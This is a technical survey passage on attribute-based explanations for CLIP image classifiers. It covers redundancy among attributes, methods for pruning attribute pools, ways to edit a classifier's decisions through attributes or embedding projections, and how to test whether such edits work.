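The synonyms raise the lemon score because colour now accounts for three of the five attributes. Deleting one colour word lowers the mean by only 0.007. A user might conclude from this that colour has little influence, although the three colour words supply about two thirds of the lemon score.

### Refitting after a deletion

In this example the other scores stayed fixed. A duplicate can take over more completely if the method recalculates the weights after the deletion. Suppose two attribute embeddings c₁ and c₂ have length 1 and cosine similarity r, and that only these two have nonzero weights. An ordinary regression writes the image embedding v as

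v = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + e

where the error e is perpendicular to both attributes. After the user removes c₁, the weight for c₂ that best fits v is the dot product v · c₂. Since c₁ · c₂ = r, c₂ · c₂ = 1 and e · c₂ = 0, this gives

new weight of c₂ = w₂ + r·w₁

If two attributes each have a weight of 0.3 and their cosine similarity is 0.9, removing one raises the other's weight to 0.57, nearly the original total of 0.6. With a similarity of 0.5, the weight would rise to 0.45, and with a similarity of 0, it would stay at 0.3.

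By the same calculation, such an edit may change a class score very little. Suppose both attributes have the same similarity s to the class name. The explanation lists the first attribute's contribution as w₁ × s, but removing it and refitting lowers the score by only w₁ × s × (1 − r). For r = 0.9, that is a tenth of the listed contribution.

Lasso gives the same formula if both weights were positive, because the penalty reduces the fit by the same amount before and after the deletion. If lasso had given the second attribute a weight of zero, refitting can give it a weight of up to r·w₁. The replacement may therefore be an attribute that the original explanation did not show. With more attributes in the fit, several can each take on part of the deleted attribute's weight.

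Whether this happens depends on how the user makes the edit. Setting a weight to zero after SpLiCE or Z-CBM has calculated it leaves the other weights unchanged. Deleting the phrase from the pool and running the method again recalculates the remaining weights, and Z-CBM also retrieves a replacement so that it still has 2,048 phrases. Retraining a classifier's final layer after removing an attribute can have a similar effect.

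### Measuring overlap

The easiest measure of overlap is the cosine similarity between attribute embeddings. Training raised the average similarity among EZPC's attribute directions from 0.692 to 0.746. These averages are a poor measure of duplication, since nearly all the pairs are unrelated phrases. The effect of pool size is better evidence of redundancy. Cutting the pool from 4,751 attributes to 3,000 random ones lowered EZPC's agreement with CLIP only from 92.92% to 92.58%, so the other 1,751 attributes added almost nothing to that agreement.

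Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the similarity among the ten attributes with the largest weights in Z-CBM. The average similarity was 0.5552 with lasso and 0.7425 with ordinary regression, so lasso makes the displayed list more varied. They calculated similarity with SigLIP instead of CLIP, so these numbers are not comparable with EZPC's.

A count of themes is easier to interpret. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) sorted its vocabulary into 120 clusters of synonyms and related words, then counted the clusters represented among each class's 25 strongest attributes. The median was 16, but it fell to 9 without the component that adjusts each attribute's contribution. A typical cluster held about 110 entries, so two words from the same cluster may still describe different properties.

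Text similarity can miss pairs such as "ripe" and "red", which go together in images more than in meaning. Gare and colleagues measured this kind of overlap using mutual information, which is how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another. On ImageNet images, the 1,024 coordinates of CLIP's embedding shared almost no information. The scores of 634 attributes shared visibly more, especially among the top five attributes of the same class. Unlike the coordinates, the attributes have names, but Gare and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations between attributes limit how far a person can interpret each score on its own. The overlap also depends on the images, since ripeness goes with red in photographs of strawberries but with yellow in photographs of bananas.

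### Random words in large pools

A large pool of attributes can contain so much overlapping information that the meaning of the words hardly affects accuracy. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on CLIP's attribute scores for bird photographs, comparing attributes written by GPT-3 with random combinations of one to five English words. The random words did as well as GPT-3's attributes with 512 attributes, only slightly worse with 256, and much worse with 64.

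The number 512 matters because it is also the length of the embedding. As with the random directions discussed earlier, a trained classifier can recover the embedding from enough independent scores, in this case 512. For example, let the embedding be (a, b) and the attributes (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The scores are then

s₁ = a
s₂ = 0.8a + 0.6b

so a = s₁ and b = (s₂ − 0.8s₁) / 0.6. With only 64 attributes, the classifier lacks most of the measurements, so it matters which ones it has.

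Yan and colleagues suggest that random words work because their embeddings are nearly perpendicular. That would help, but it isn't necessary, since the reconstruction in the example is exact even though the two attributes have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Overlap does make the reconstruction more sensitive to errors. If the similarity were 0.99, the divisor would be 0.14 instead of 0.6, and a small error in a score would grow about sevenfold.

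The team also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". These phrases beat random words in small pools, where their meaning helped, but fell behind in large ones because adding more wing colours supplies few new measurements.

A 2026 control experiment by Gare and colleagues found a larger advantage for real attributes. They used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers, and kept up to 1,024 attributes from each pool. They trained every classifier on labelled ImageNet images and also tested it on ImageNet-R, a collection of art, cartoons and other renditions.

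| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for random strings | 65.37% | 37.26% |
| Scores for attributes from VAW, a visual attribute dataset | 69.83% | 42.61% |
| Scores for attributes from three combined pools | 71.05% | 46.61% |
| CLIP's raw embedding | 73.10% | 52.15% |

Real attributes beat random strings by 5.7 points on ImageNet and by 9.4 on ImageNet-R, so their meaning helped. But random strings still reached more than 90% of the best attribute pool's accuracy on ImageNet. In principle, 1,024 independent strings would lose nothing. The random strings may have fallen short because CLIP gives many meaningless strings similar embeddings, which makes the reconstruction fragile. The two experiments also used different images and kinds of random text, so they don't necessarily conflict.

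In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers could reach over 85% accuracy on ImageNet-100 with random strings, or even terms from Roman law, as attributes. They trace this to the structure of many concept bottleneck models, in which one linear layer calculates the attribute values and a second calculates the class. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the attributes need not restrict the classifier at all. They propose setting negative values to zero while the model calculates the attribute values, so that the two layers are no longer equivalent to one. They also recommend comparing relevant attributes with irrelevant ones as a standard test.

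### Ways to shorten a pool

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-3 three questions about each class, twice each, and combined the answers, which produced repeats. They then removed any attribute with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one already on the list, measuring similarity with CLIP's text encoder combined with a separate sentence encoder. They also removed attributes that had a similarity above 0.85 to a class name, were longer than 30 characters, or scored low on the training images. The final models had 211 attributes for birds and 4,505 for ImageNet.

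The 0.9 threshold is still common, and *Concept Flow Models* (2026) and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) both use it. This filter takes little compute and needs no images, but its result can depend on the order of the list. Suppose "yellow" has a similarity of 0.92 to both "canary yellow" and "golden yellow", which have a similarity of 0.85 to each other. If "yellow" comes first, the filter removes the other two, but if "canary yellow" comes first, it removes "yellow" and keeps both specific phrases. A threshold on text similarity will also keep both "ripe" and "red" if their embeddings are far enough apart, no matter how closely their scores agree on the images.

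**Coverage and discrimination.** LaBo, the method that Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, introduced, chooses a fixed number of attributes for each class by maximising

α × Σ D(c) + β × Σ max cos(c′, c)

The first sum adds up D(c) over the chosen attributes c. D(c) is high if c matches the training images of only a few classes. The second sum measures coverage. For every candidate c′, it adds the similarity between c′ and the closest chosen attribute. The settings α and β balance the two sums.

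Suppose the candidates are "yellow", "golden" and "dimpled skin". "Yellow" and "golden" have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to "dimpled skin". After LaBo selects "yellow", coverage is 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.4. Adding "golden" would raise it to 2.5, and adding "dimpled skin" would raise it to 2.9. "Golden" adds little coverage, but LaBo may still select it if its D(c) is high enough.

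The method needs labelled images to calculate D(c), so it is no longer zero-shot. It also selects attributes for each class separately, which allows near-duplicates across classes. LaBo's bird list has 10,000 attributes at the default of 50 per class.

**Learned short lists.** Yan and colleagues reduced the bird list to 32 attributes in total. Their method first learns 32 vectors that help a classifier separate the species, with a penalty that keeps the vectors close to the text embeddings. It then replaces each vector with the nearest unused attribute from GPT-3's pool and trains a new classifier on those attributes' scores. The table compares this with other ways of choosing 32 attributes.

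| Selection method | Birds | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average similarity to the images | 18.00% | 62.79% |
| One attribute from each cluster of similar embeddings | 32.76% | 64.41% |
| Attributes closest to the pool's main directions | 35.83% | 64.99% |
| Random choice from the pool | 40.58% | 64.34% |
| Learned selection | 60.27% | 66.30% |

Choosing one attribute from each cluster did worse on birds than choosing attributes at random. A varied list may include many properties that all birds share, so removing synonyms is not enough to make a list useful. The learned list avoids this problem, but it requires labelled images and suits only the classes it was trained on. It also loses some accuracy, reaching 64.05% with 400 attributes.

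Lasso shortens the list of attributes separately for each image, so it works with a pool of any size and needs no labels. Z-CBM's top ten attributes had more in common with those of a trained label-free model under lasso (85.27%) than under ordinary regression (76.87%). But small details of the image can affect which of two near-duplicates lasso keeps, so the explanations for two similar photographs may use different words for the same property.

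Elastic net, a related method, adds a penalty on the squares of the weights. For two identical attributes with a total weight of w, that penalty is w² if one attribute has all the weight and w²/2 if the weight is split equally. Elastic net therefore favours an even split, which is more stable but makes the list longer. Oikarinen and colleagues use elastic net for their final layer, with settings close to pure lasso, and keep 25 to 35 attributes per class.

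A **determinantal point process** draws random subsets and favours varied ones. The probability of a subset is proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two attributes with cosine similarity r, that determinant is 1 − r². It equals 0.75 for a similarity of 0.5, 0.19 for 0.9 and zero for exact duplicates, so the process never selects two identical attributes together.

In *Beyond Heuristic Prompting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first apply the usual 0.9 threshold to attributes written by a language model. They then combine the remaining attributes in groups of three and use a determinantal point process to select 16 or 50 of these groups for each class. The process needs no labelled images. Across 11 datasets, it helped most with few prompts, and adding prompts beyond 24 helped little.

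Each prompt also contains the class name, so part of this pattern could come from the averaging effect described earlier. If the wording effects have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average over n prompts is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.52σ² for 24 prompts and 0.51σ² for 50. More varied prompts reduce this variance by lowering ρ.

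**Agents that adjust the list.** Jiang and colleagues' agent treats two attributes as redundant if they support the same classes by nearly the same amounts, and keeps the one with the larger total contribution. This can catch duplicates that are worded quite differently. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, the agent finished with nine attributes after four rounds.

With about one attribute per class, the method was 6.15 points more accurate than LaBo with the same number, averaged over five datasets. It was also 0.51 points more accurate than LaBo with three times as many attributes. On CIFAR-100, revising the list raised the language model's interpretability score from 67.90% to 79.30%. Without the agent's fact-check, the score was 39.60%, so a short list alone did not make the explanations good. The fact-check becomes expensive for large datasets.

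Jiang and colleagues suggest that a reasonable pool size lies between log₂ n and d, where n is the number of classes and d is the length of the embedding. For 200 bird species and embeddings of 512 numbers, the range is 8 to 512 attributes. The lower limit exists because k yes-or-no attributes can distinguish at most 2ᵏ classes. A pool that small performs poorly, though, as Yan and colleagues' method reached only 31.67% with eight attributes. Above the upper limit, random words can supply about as much information as real attributes.

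### When overlap is useful

Removing all overlap between attributes would make a classifier fragile, because a photograph often hides part of the object. A red crest and a red breast are partly redundant for recognising a cardinal, but if a branch covers the breast, the crest still shows the colour. A selection method that kept only "red breast" would lose that evidence.

Liu and colleagues use this kind of backup when they join attributes with "or", as in "T-shaped flattened head or smooth gray body" for a hammerhead shark. They found that prompts written by CuPL often joined more than four attributes with "and", which they consider less robust. In their own method, accuracy was highest with three attributes per prompt and fell with more. A user can't tell from a prompt's single score which of the three attributes matched the image.

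A redundant attribute is useful only if it can still work when the first attribute fails. "Arm rests" and "armrests" will fail on the same photographs, so keeping both adds nothing. "Red" and "ripe" can also fail together, since both count against the colourless strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch.

Attributes that serve as useful backups for one another also make it harder to remove an unwanted influence, as synonyms do. If a user deletes "red breast" to stop the classifier relying on colour, "red crest" may still lead to the same answer. Labelling both phrases as colour attributes would let the user keep them for ordinary photographs and remove them together when colour is misleading.

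## Ways to edit a decision through its attributes

Besides deleting an attribute from a list, a user can change a classifier's decisions by correcting the attribute scores of a single image, adding attributes to a class, changing the class embedding directly, or telling the classifier how to infer a class from the attributes. These edits differ in how many images they affect, how easy they are to undo, and what else they change.

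### Correcting the scores of one image

Overwriting a wrong attribute in Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model can change the predicted class of only the photo being edited. The model may make the same mistake on the next photo.

The user knows what to enter because this model learned its attributes from yes-or-no labels, where 0 means "absent". CLIP's attribute scores have no fixed value that means "absent". In the invented example of the yellow eggplant, "dimpled skin" scored 0.20 although the skin was smooth. "Eggplant" would win only if the three lemon scores added up to less than 0.72, so the user would have to lower "dimpled skin" to below 0.16. The user cannot tell from CLIP whether a score that low is right for smooth skin.

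The number of attributes is another obstacle. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *Chat-CBM* that correcting CLIP-based bottlenecks by hand is nearly infeasible, because they use hundreds or thousands of attributes and a person cannot tell which ones are worth changing. Their system gives a short list of attributes to a language model, which picks the class. A user can then correct the list in ordinary words.

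In one example from the Chat-CBM paper, the system misclassified a crested auklet, a dark seabird, as a rhinoceros auklet after wrongly predicting a black eye and a black bill. It gave the right answer when the user wrote that the eye was white and the bill orange-red. It also did so when the user instead mentioned a forward-arching feather on the head, which was not among the system's attributes. An ordinary bottleneck could not use the feather, because its final layer has weights only for the attributes it was trained on. But Chat-CBM's language model receives only text and does not check the photo for a feather, so a mistaken user could just as easily turn a right answer into a wrong one.

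He and colleagues also tested such edits on datasets without attribute labels, using a second language model as the simulated user. This model received the 20 highest-scoring attributes and could emphasise, remove or add one at a time. Within five edits, Chat-CBM became more accurate than ordinary bottleneck models trained on all the labelled images. However, the simulated user also received the correct class. The experiment therefore shows that Chat-CBM is easy to steer, but real users often won't know the correct class and would probably improve accuracy less.

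### Adding alternatives to a class's list

Changing a class's attribute list can affect any image, because the classifier compares every image with every class. Menon and Vondrick's wedding edit, for example, added clothing from other traditions to a list written for Western weddings.

To test the edit, Menon and Vondrick collected ten photos for each of four wedding traditions, from West Africa, China, Japan and northern India. They added "wedding" to the 1,000 ImageNet classes and removed "bridegroom", which overlapped with it. For each tradition, they copied GPT-3's list and replaced the Western items with local counterparts, such as replacing the tuxedo with a dashiki. The classifier averages the attribute scores in each of the five lists, including the original, and predicts "wedding" if any average is higher than the score of every other class.

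Merging the lists into one can change which class the classifier picks. Suppose a photo of a Japanese wedding scores 0.28 on the Japanese list for "wedding" and 0.23 on each of the others, while the best rival class scores 0.25 (these numbers are invented). With separate lists, the classifier uses the highest score, 0.28, and picks "wedding". With a merged list, it would use the mean, 0.24, and pick the rival class.

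Menon and Vondrick report significantly higher accuracy than CLIP on the non-Western subgroups. With only ten photos per tradition, though, a single photo changes a subgroup's accuracy by ten percentage points, so the size of each gain is uncertain. The test set contained only weddings, so it couldn't measure false positives. The edit could produce them, because it gives "wedding" five chances to score highest and every other class one. For example, the classifier might now label some photos from ImageNet's "kimono" class as weddings. A comparison with five lists of random words would show how much of the gain comes from the extra chances.

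*EvdCLIP* (2025) applies a similar edit to image search. For the query "wedding wallpaper", adding descriptions of traditional Chinese weddings made the system return a wider range of pictures.

### Many attributes, of which only the closest count

*Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to every class. It reports that CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears, but only 45.2% of peeled pears and 30.3% of puréed ones. One embedding has to represent all these pears, although they look very different.

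Their method asks a language model for many kinds of attributes: the states an object can be in, its varieties, its usual surroundings, and the regions and income levels of the places where people might photograph it. This produces hundreds of descriptions per class. CLIP compares the image with all of them, but only the k closest count towards the class score:

s(c, x) = (1/k) × (sum of the k highest attribute scores for class c)

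Moayeri and colleagues set k to 16. A photo of puréed pear can therefore score well as a pear without resembling a whole one. The table compares their method with using CLIP's class names alone and with Menon and Vondrick's method, which averages all the attributes. DollarStreet contains photos from regions and households with different incomes, and the "states" datasets show objects in different conditions, such as sliced or diced.

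| Test | Class name only | Average of all attributes | Average of the 16 closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet, all images | 51.51% | 49.78% | 52.70% |
| DollarStreet, worst income group | 34.76% | 32.91% | 37.21% |
| DollarStreet, hardest 20% of subgroups | 11.01% | 11.19% | 15.05% |
| States, all images | 66.71% | 63.65% | 67.92% |
| States, hardest 20% of subgroups | 21.73% | 20.98% | 23.64% |

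The gains are largest for the hardest subgroups, as intended, but accuracy on them is still low. On GeoDE, another dataset of photos from different regions, random words did almost as well as the new method (91.59% against 91.75%).

Changing k edits every class at once. When k equals the number of attributes, the score is the ordinary mean. Lowering k at first raises both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst 5% of classes, but below a certain point overall accuracy falls while the worst classes continue to improve. When k is 1, an unusual pear needs to match only one description, but a rival class can also win through a single description that happens to fit.

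Under this rule, an attribute that is not among the 16 closest to an image has no effect on the image's score, so irrelevant entries in a list do little harm. If a user deletes one of the 16, the 17th closest takes its place, and the score will hardly change if the replacement is a near-synonym of the deleted attribute.

Reading the lists can also reveal likely errors before the classifier processes any images. In one task, the language model listed gibbons under both "ape" and "monkey". Gibbons are apes, but CLIP classified only 14% of them correctly, compared with 93.5% of other apes. Removing "gibbon" from the monkey list would be an obvious edit to try.

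### Making a new class from an old one

PEEB, the classifier that compares 12 parts of a bird with 12 written descriptions, lets a user create a class by writing text. Pham and colleagues gave it a photo of an Eastern Bluebird, which was not among its 200 species, and it classified the bird as an Indigo Bunting, another blue bird.

The PEEB paper copied the bunting's 12 descriptions to a new class and rewrote two of them, for the throat and the wings. The new wording came from a birdwatching website, which describes the male bluebird as deep blue above and brick-red on the throat and breast. PEEB now predicted "Eastern Bluebird" out of 201 species.

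The other ten descriptions are identical, so they add the same amount to both species' scores, and only the throat and wings can separate the bluebird from the bunting. The wings scored 0.57 with the old description and 0.74 with the new one, which gives the bluebird a lead of 0.17 from the wings alone.

Adding a class leaves the scores of the existing species unchanged, but the new class can now score highest on photos that PEEB previously assigned to those species. Pham and colleagues illustrate the edit with only one photo, so their example doesn't show how many real buntings PEEB would now label as bluebirds. PEEB's pre-training data covered nearly all bird species, so it may have included bluebirds. PEEB's accuracy on species left out of training is better evidence that a new description can define a class.

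### Subtracting an attribute from a class embedding

A user can also leave the words alone and change the class embedding. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, subtract a small multiple of an unwanted attribute:

tₖ′ = tₖ − λc

Here tₖ is the embedding of class k, c is the text embedding of the unwanted attribute, and λ sets the strength of the edit. If there are several, c is the average of their embeddings. CLIP computes the new class embedding once and uses it for all images.

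To find attributes worth subtracting, Feng and colleagues counted how often each attribute appeared in the images that CLIP assigned to each class. They used a dataset with 20 classes and 64 human-labelled attributes. Many of the images that CLIP labelled "bottle" showed heads, ears or torsos, which suggests that CLIP associated bottles with people. The team chose ten classes with this kind of problem and subtracted 13 attributes, such as "head", "hand" and "skin", with λ = 0.1.

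The edit raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.6796 to 0.7042. Feng and colleagues had chosen λ by trial and error on the training images. They also tried learning a separate λ for each class from a few labelled images. With one image per class, the F1 score rose to 0.7001, but accuracy fell from 78.20% to 76.37%. With 16 images per class, accuracy was 78.44%, almost the same as before the edit.

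The choice of attributes is also open to question, because heads and legs are relevant to classes such as "horse" and "bird", which were among the ten used. CLIP may still have given these attributes too much weight.

The formula suggests another side effect. After the edit, the score of image v is

v · tₖ′ = v · tₖ − λ(v · c)

so each image loses λ times its own score for the attribute. Suppose "head" scores 0.26 on a photo of a person with a bottle and 0.20 on a photo of a bottle alone (invented numbers). With λ = 0.1, the bottle score falls by 0.026 in the first case and 0.020 in the second. Most of the drop has nothing to do with whether a head is visible, because CLIP gives even absent attributes a fairly high score. The edit therefore mainly makes "bottle" a less likely answer for every image, unless CLIP rescales the new embedding to its original length, which would offset part of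 the drop. Subtracting a random word would be a good way to measure this general effect.

### Projecting a direction out

Subtraction removes a fixed amount of the attribute, however much of it the class embedding contains. Projection removes exactly the amount that is there:

tₖ′ = tₖ − ((tₖ · c) / (c · c)) × c

For example, if tₖ = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (1, 0), projection gives (0, 0.6), while subtraction with λ = 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.6). The projected embedding is perpendicular to c, so its similarity to the attribute is zero.

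Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, used projection to stop CLIP from relying on the background. A user writes prompts that describe the unwanted attribute, such as a land or water background, and puts their embeddings in the columns of a matrix A. The matrix

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

then removes all of these directions at once, where I is the identity matrix. CLIP multiplies every class embedding by P₀ before comparing it with images. This needs no training and no labelled images, but the user has to know which attribute causes the problem.

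The main test was Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on land or water backgrounds, which make four groups. Accuracy on the worst group matters most because a classifier that uses only the background can do well on typical pictures and fail on the rest. A linear classifier trained on labelled Waterbirds images reached 93.5% accuracy on average but 7.9% on its worst group.

Projection alone helped only a little, as the table below shows. The prompts may not capture the whole of an attribute, so Chuang and colleagues added a calibration step. It uses pairs of prompts that should mean the same once the unwanted attribute is gone, such as "landbird with water background" and "landbird with land background". The calibrated matrix P minimises

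‖P − P₀‖² + (μ/|S|) × Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of a pair, |S| is the number of pairs, and μ sets how strongly the two must agree. The first term keeps P close to the original projection. The results below are for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond or dark hair and the unwanted attribute is gender.

| Class embeddings | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
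|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.3% | 39.6% | 82.3% | 75.9% |
| Projected | 83.6% | 48.1% | 86.4% | 61.4% |
| Projected and calibrated | 78.7% | 74.0% | 84.4% | 82.2% |

On CelebA, plain projection raised average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy, which it was meant to improve, by 14.5 points. The published table lists the same figures for another model on Waterbirds, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. Calibration improved worst-group accuracy on both datasets. Raising μ from 200 to 1,000 increased worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.8% to 74.0% but lowered the average from 80.8% to 78.7%, a trade-off similar to the one Moayeri and colleagues found with k.

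### Letting a language model choose what to remove

RoboShot, the method that Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, introduced, also uses projection but gets the attributes from a language model. The user supplies only a description of the task. RoboShot then works as follows:

1. A language model answers a question about misleading differences between the classes. For Waterbirds, it might name "water background" and "land background".
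2. RoboShot subtracts one text embedding from the other to get a harmful direction. The subtraction cancels most of what the two phrases have in common.
3. The language model also names real differences, such as a short or long beak, which give a helpful direction.
4. RoboShot removes each harmful direction from the image embedding by projection.
5. It then doubles the part of the image embedding that lies along each helpful direction, and CLIP chooses a class as usual.

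If x is the image embedding, v a harmful direction and u a helpful one, steps 4 and 5 are

x ← x − ((x · v) / (v · v)) × v
x ← x + ((x · u) / (u · u)) × u

RoboShot changes the image embedding, whereas Chuang and colleagues change the class embeddings. For plain projection this makes little difference, because (P₀x) · t equals x · (P₀t). Either way, the edit applies to every image and every class. On Waterbirds, RoboShot had these effects:

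| Model | Average before | Average after | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.7% | 82.0% | 27.9% | 54.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.7% | 79.9% | 27.3% | 45.2% |
| AltCLIP | 90.1% | 78.5% | 35.8% | 54.8% |
| ALIGN | 72.0% | 50.9% | 50.3% | 41.0% |

Adila and colleagues describe the overall loss of accuracy as trivial. This may be true across all nine of their datasets, some of which contain only text, but three of these four models lost between 9 and 21 points on Waterbirds. For ALIGN, another CLIP-type model, even accuracy on the worst group fell. The method worked better on CelebA, where CLIP ViT-B/32 improved both on average (80.1% to 84.8%) and in the worst group (72.7% to 80.5%).

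Most of the benefit came from removing harmful directions. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, removal alone raised worst-group accuracy to 50.4%, while strengthening helpful attributes alone raised it only to 30.2%. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP is poor at recognising details such as the shape of a beak.

The results also depend on which model suggests the attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 54.4% with attributes from ChatGPT, but between 32.4% and 39.9% with attributes from three weaker models. On PACS, a dataset of photos, drawings and paintings, attributes from all three weaker models lowered worst-group accuracy. A person could avoid some of these failures by reading the suggested attributes first, since they are few and in plain words.

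A simpler remedy is to mention the background in the prompts. Adila and colleagues tested CLIP with labels such as "landbird with water background", which raised worst-group accuracy from 27.9% to 43.5% with ViT-B/32 but lowered it from 27.3% to 10.4% with ViT-L/14. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) averages prompts with different backgrounds into one embedding for each class. This helped when the keywords were well chosen but lowered worst-group accuracy when they were not.

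Some newer methods remove directions without naming them. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) finds the main directions of variation in caption embeddings and projects them out of image embeddings, so a model describes fewer things that are not in the picture. These directions are computed statistically, so a user has no named attribute to read or reconsider.

### Correcting the classifier in sentences

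All the edits to lists and embeddings keep the same final step, in which CLIP adds up or compares numbers. Chat-CBM replaces this step with a language model, so a user can also change how the system reasons from attributes to a class.

The system first converts the image into a list of attributes. If the dataset has attribute labels, the list includes every attribute with a predicted value above 0.5. Otherwise, it includes the ten attributes that CLIP scores highest. An ordinary classifier then makes a shortlist of classes, often only two in the bird experiments. The language model receives the image's attributes, the shortlist, some labelled examples of each class written as attribute lists, and optionally a description of each class. It then writes a short analysis and chooses a class, without any change to its weights.

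Using a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, He and colleagues reached 81.5% accuracy on birds, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.4% on animals but fell from 98.8% to 98.6% on blood cells. The system is not zero-shot, because it needs labelled images for its examples and for the classifier that makes the shortlist. On ImageNet, it reached 66.7% with two labelled images per class, while an ordinary bottleneck trained on all the images reached 84.1%.

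In the auklet example, the user could also correct the answer without mentioning any attribute of the bird. The user told the system to compare the whole list of attributes with the examples instead of relying on one or two. The language model then identified the list as closer to the examples of crested auklets, even though it still contained the wrong eye and bill colours. A user might also tell the system to ignore size, or to focus on it when two particular species are hard to tell apart.

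This is the most flexible edit, but its effect is the hardest to verify, because the language model's written reason may not be what determined its answer. A user is also most likely to object when the answer is wrong. If the shortlist has only two classes, any objection may make the model switch to the other one, whatever the user says about attributes. Asking the model to think again without giving a reason would be a simple control.

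The language model also uses information about the classes that did not come from the image. On animals, Chat-CBM was more accurate than an ordinary network that worked directly from the images (96.4% against 95.3%). Adding written class descriptions raised accuracy on birds from 73.8% to 80.1% with a 14-billion-parameter model. Some of this information may come from the class names on the shortlist, which would bring back the class-name confound in a new form.

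### Reach, reversibility and side effects

The table compares the four kinds of edit.

| What the edit changes | What the user supplies | What the system recalculates | Which images it can affect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute scores of one image | A correct value or a new fact | The class of that image | That image only | Restore the old value |
| Attribute list of a class | Words | The score of that class | All images | Restore the old list |
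| Class embedding | Unwanted attributes, and for subtraction a strength λ | One class embedding (subtraction) or all of them (projection) | All images | Go back to a saved copy |
| Step from attributes to class | A sentence | The language model's answer | One image, or all if the sentence becomes a standing instruction | Delete the sentence and ask again |

None of these edits changes the weights of CLIP or the language model, so a user who keeps the original text and embeddings can reverse any of them. Even without the original embedding, a user who knows λ and the attribute can reverse a subtraction by adding the vector back, provided that nobody has rescaled the result. Projection needs the most care because the amount it removed cannot be recovered from the projected embedding alone. A system that stores only projected image embeddings would have to process every image again to recover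 the originals.

An edit's side effects depend largely on whether it changes attribute words or embedding directions. Deleting "yellow" from the lemon list leaves the word on the lists for bananas and canaries. Projecting the "yellow" direction out of all class embeddings removes it for every class and also weakens anything else that shares the direction, because a vector doesn't store each meaning separately.

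Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a landbird over water, whose embedding they describe as 0.7 parts "water" and 0.3 parts "landbird". Ideally, the projection would remove a direction that is pure "water", but the language model's phrases are imprecise, so the direction is 0.9 parts "water" and 0.1 parts "landbird". Removing it reduces "water" from 0.7 to −0.02 and "landbird" from 0.3 to 0.22. The classifier now gives the right answer because "water" fell much further, but it has lost about a quarter of its evidence about the bird. The loss would be greater if the two meanings overlapped more.

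The loss matters more for some classes than for others. If c has length 1, projecting it out changes the difference between the scores of classes k and l by

−(v · c) × ((tₖ − tₗ) · c)

If the embeddings of two classes, tₖ and tₗ, contain the same amount of c, then (tₖ − tₗ) · c is zero and projecting out c doesn't change how the classifier ranks them against each other. If they differ mainly along c, the edit removes most of what separates them. Projecting out "yellow" may help with a yellow eggplant, leave "bus" and "truck" almost unchanged, and make lemons much harder to tell from limes. A user can find the pairs at risk before making the edit, without any images, by computing (tₖ − tₗ) · c for every pair of classes.

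Projection can also leave some of the unwanted attribute behind. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) cites earlier work on word embeddings in which gender bias remained in the distances between words that researchers had supposedly made neutral. If the same happens in CLIP, a class embedding can have zero similarity to the word "male" and still favour pictures of men through associated attributes, such as clothing or a workplace. The paper also argues that removing the parts of CLIP's embeddings most closely linked to gender inevitably makes the embeddings worse, because this removes so much other information.

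## Testing whether an edit changes the model's behaviour

Suppose a user deletes "yellow" from the lemon list and the photo of the yellow eggplant now gets the right label. This one success is weak evidence for the edit. The two classes' scores may have been so close that any small change would have reversed their order, and the same edit may have made the model mislabel many real lemons as limes.

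### What a test has to show

A convincing test of an edit establishes five things:

1. **Decisions change.** The flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes, measures this.
2. **They change in the intended direction.** A flip from "lemon" to "school bus" raises the flip rate, but it doesn't help someone who wants the answer "eggplant".
3. **They change more than under a random control**, which applies the same edit to randomly chosen attributes.
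4. **Other images and classes do not suffer.**
5. **The change occurs in the model that people will use.** If CLIP makes the decisions and a surrogate only explains them, editing the surrogate has no effect on the decisions.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports corrections and new errors separately for an edit that raised the scores of attributes that labels marked as present in each image. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%, because the edit corrected 41.08% of the errors and spoiled 2.67% of the correct answers. On birds, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%, with 60.67% of the errors corrected and 9.92% of the correct answers spoiled. Because the bird model started with far more correct answers than errors, its net gain of 6.7 points came from correcting about 14 answers and spoiling about 8 in every 100 photos.

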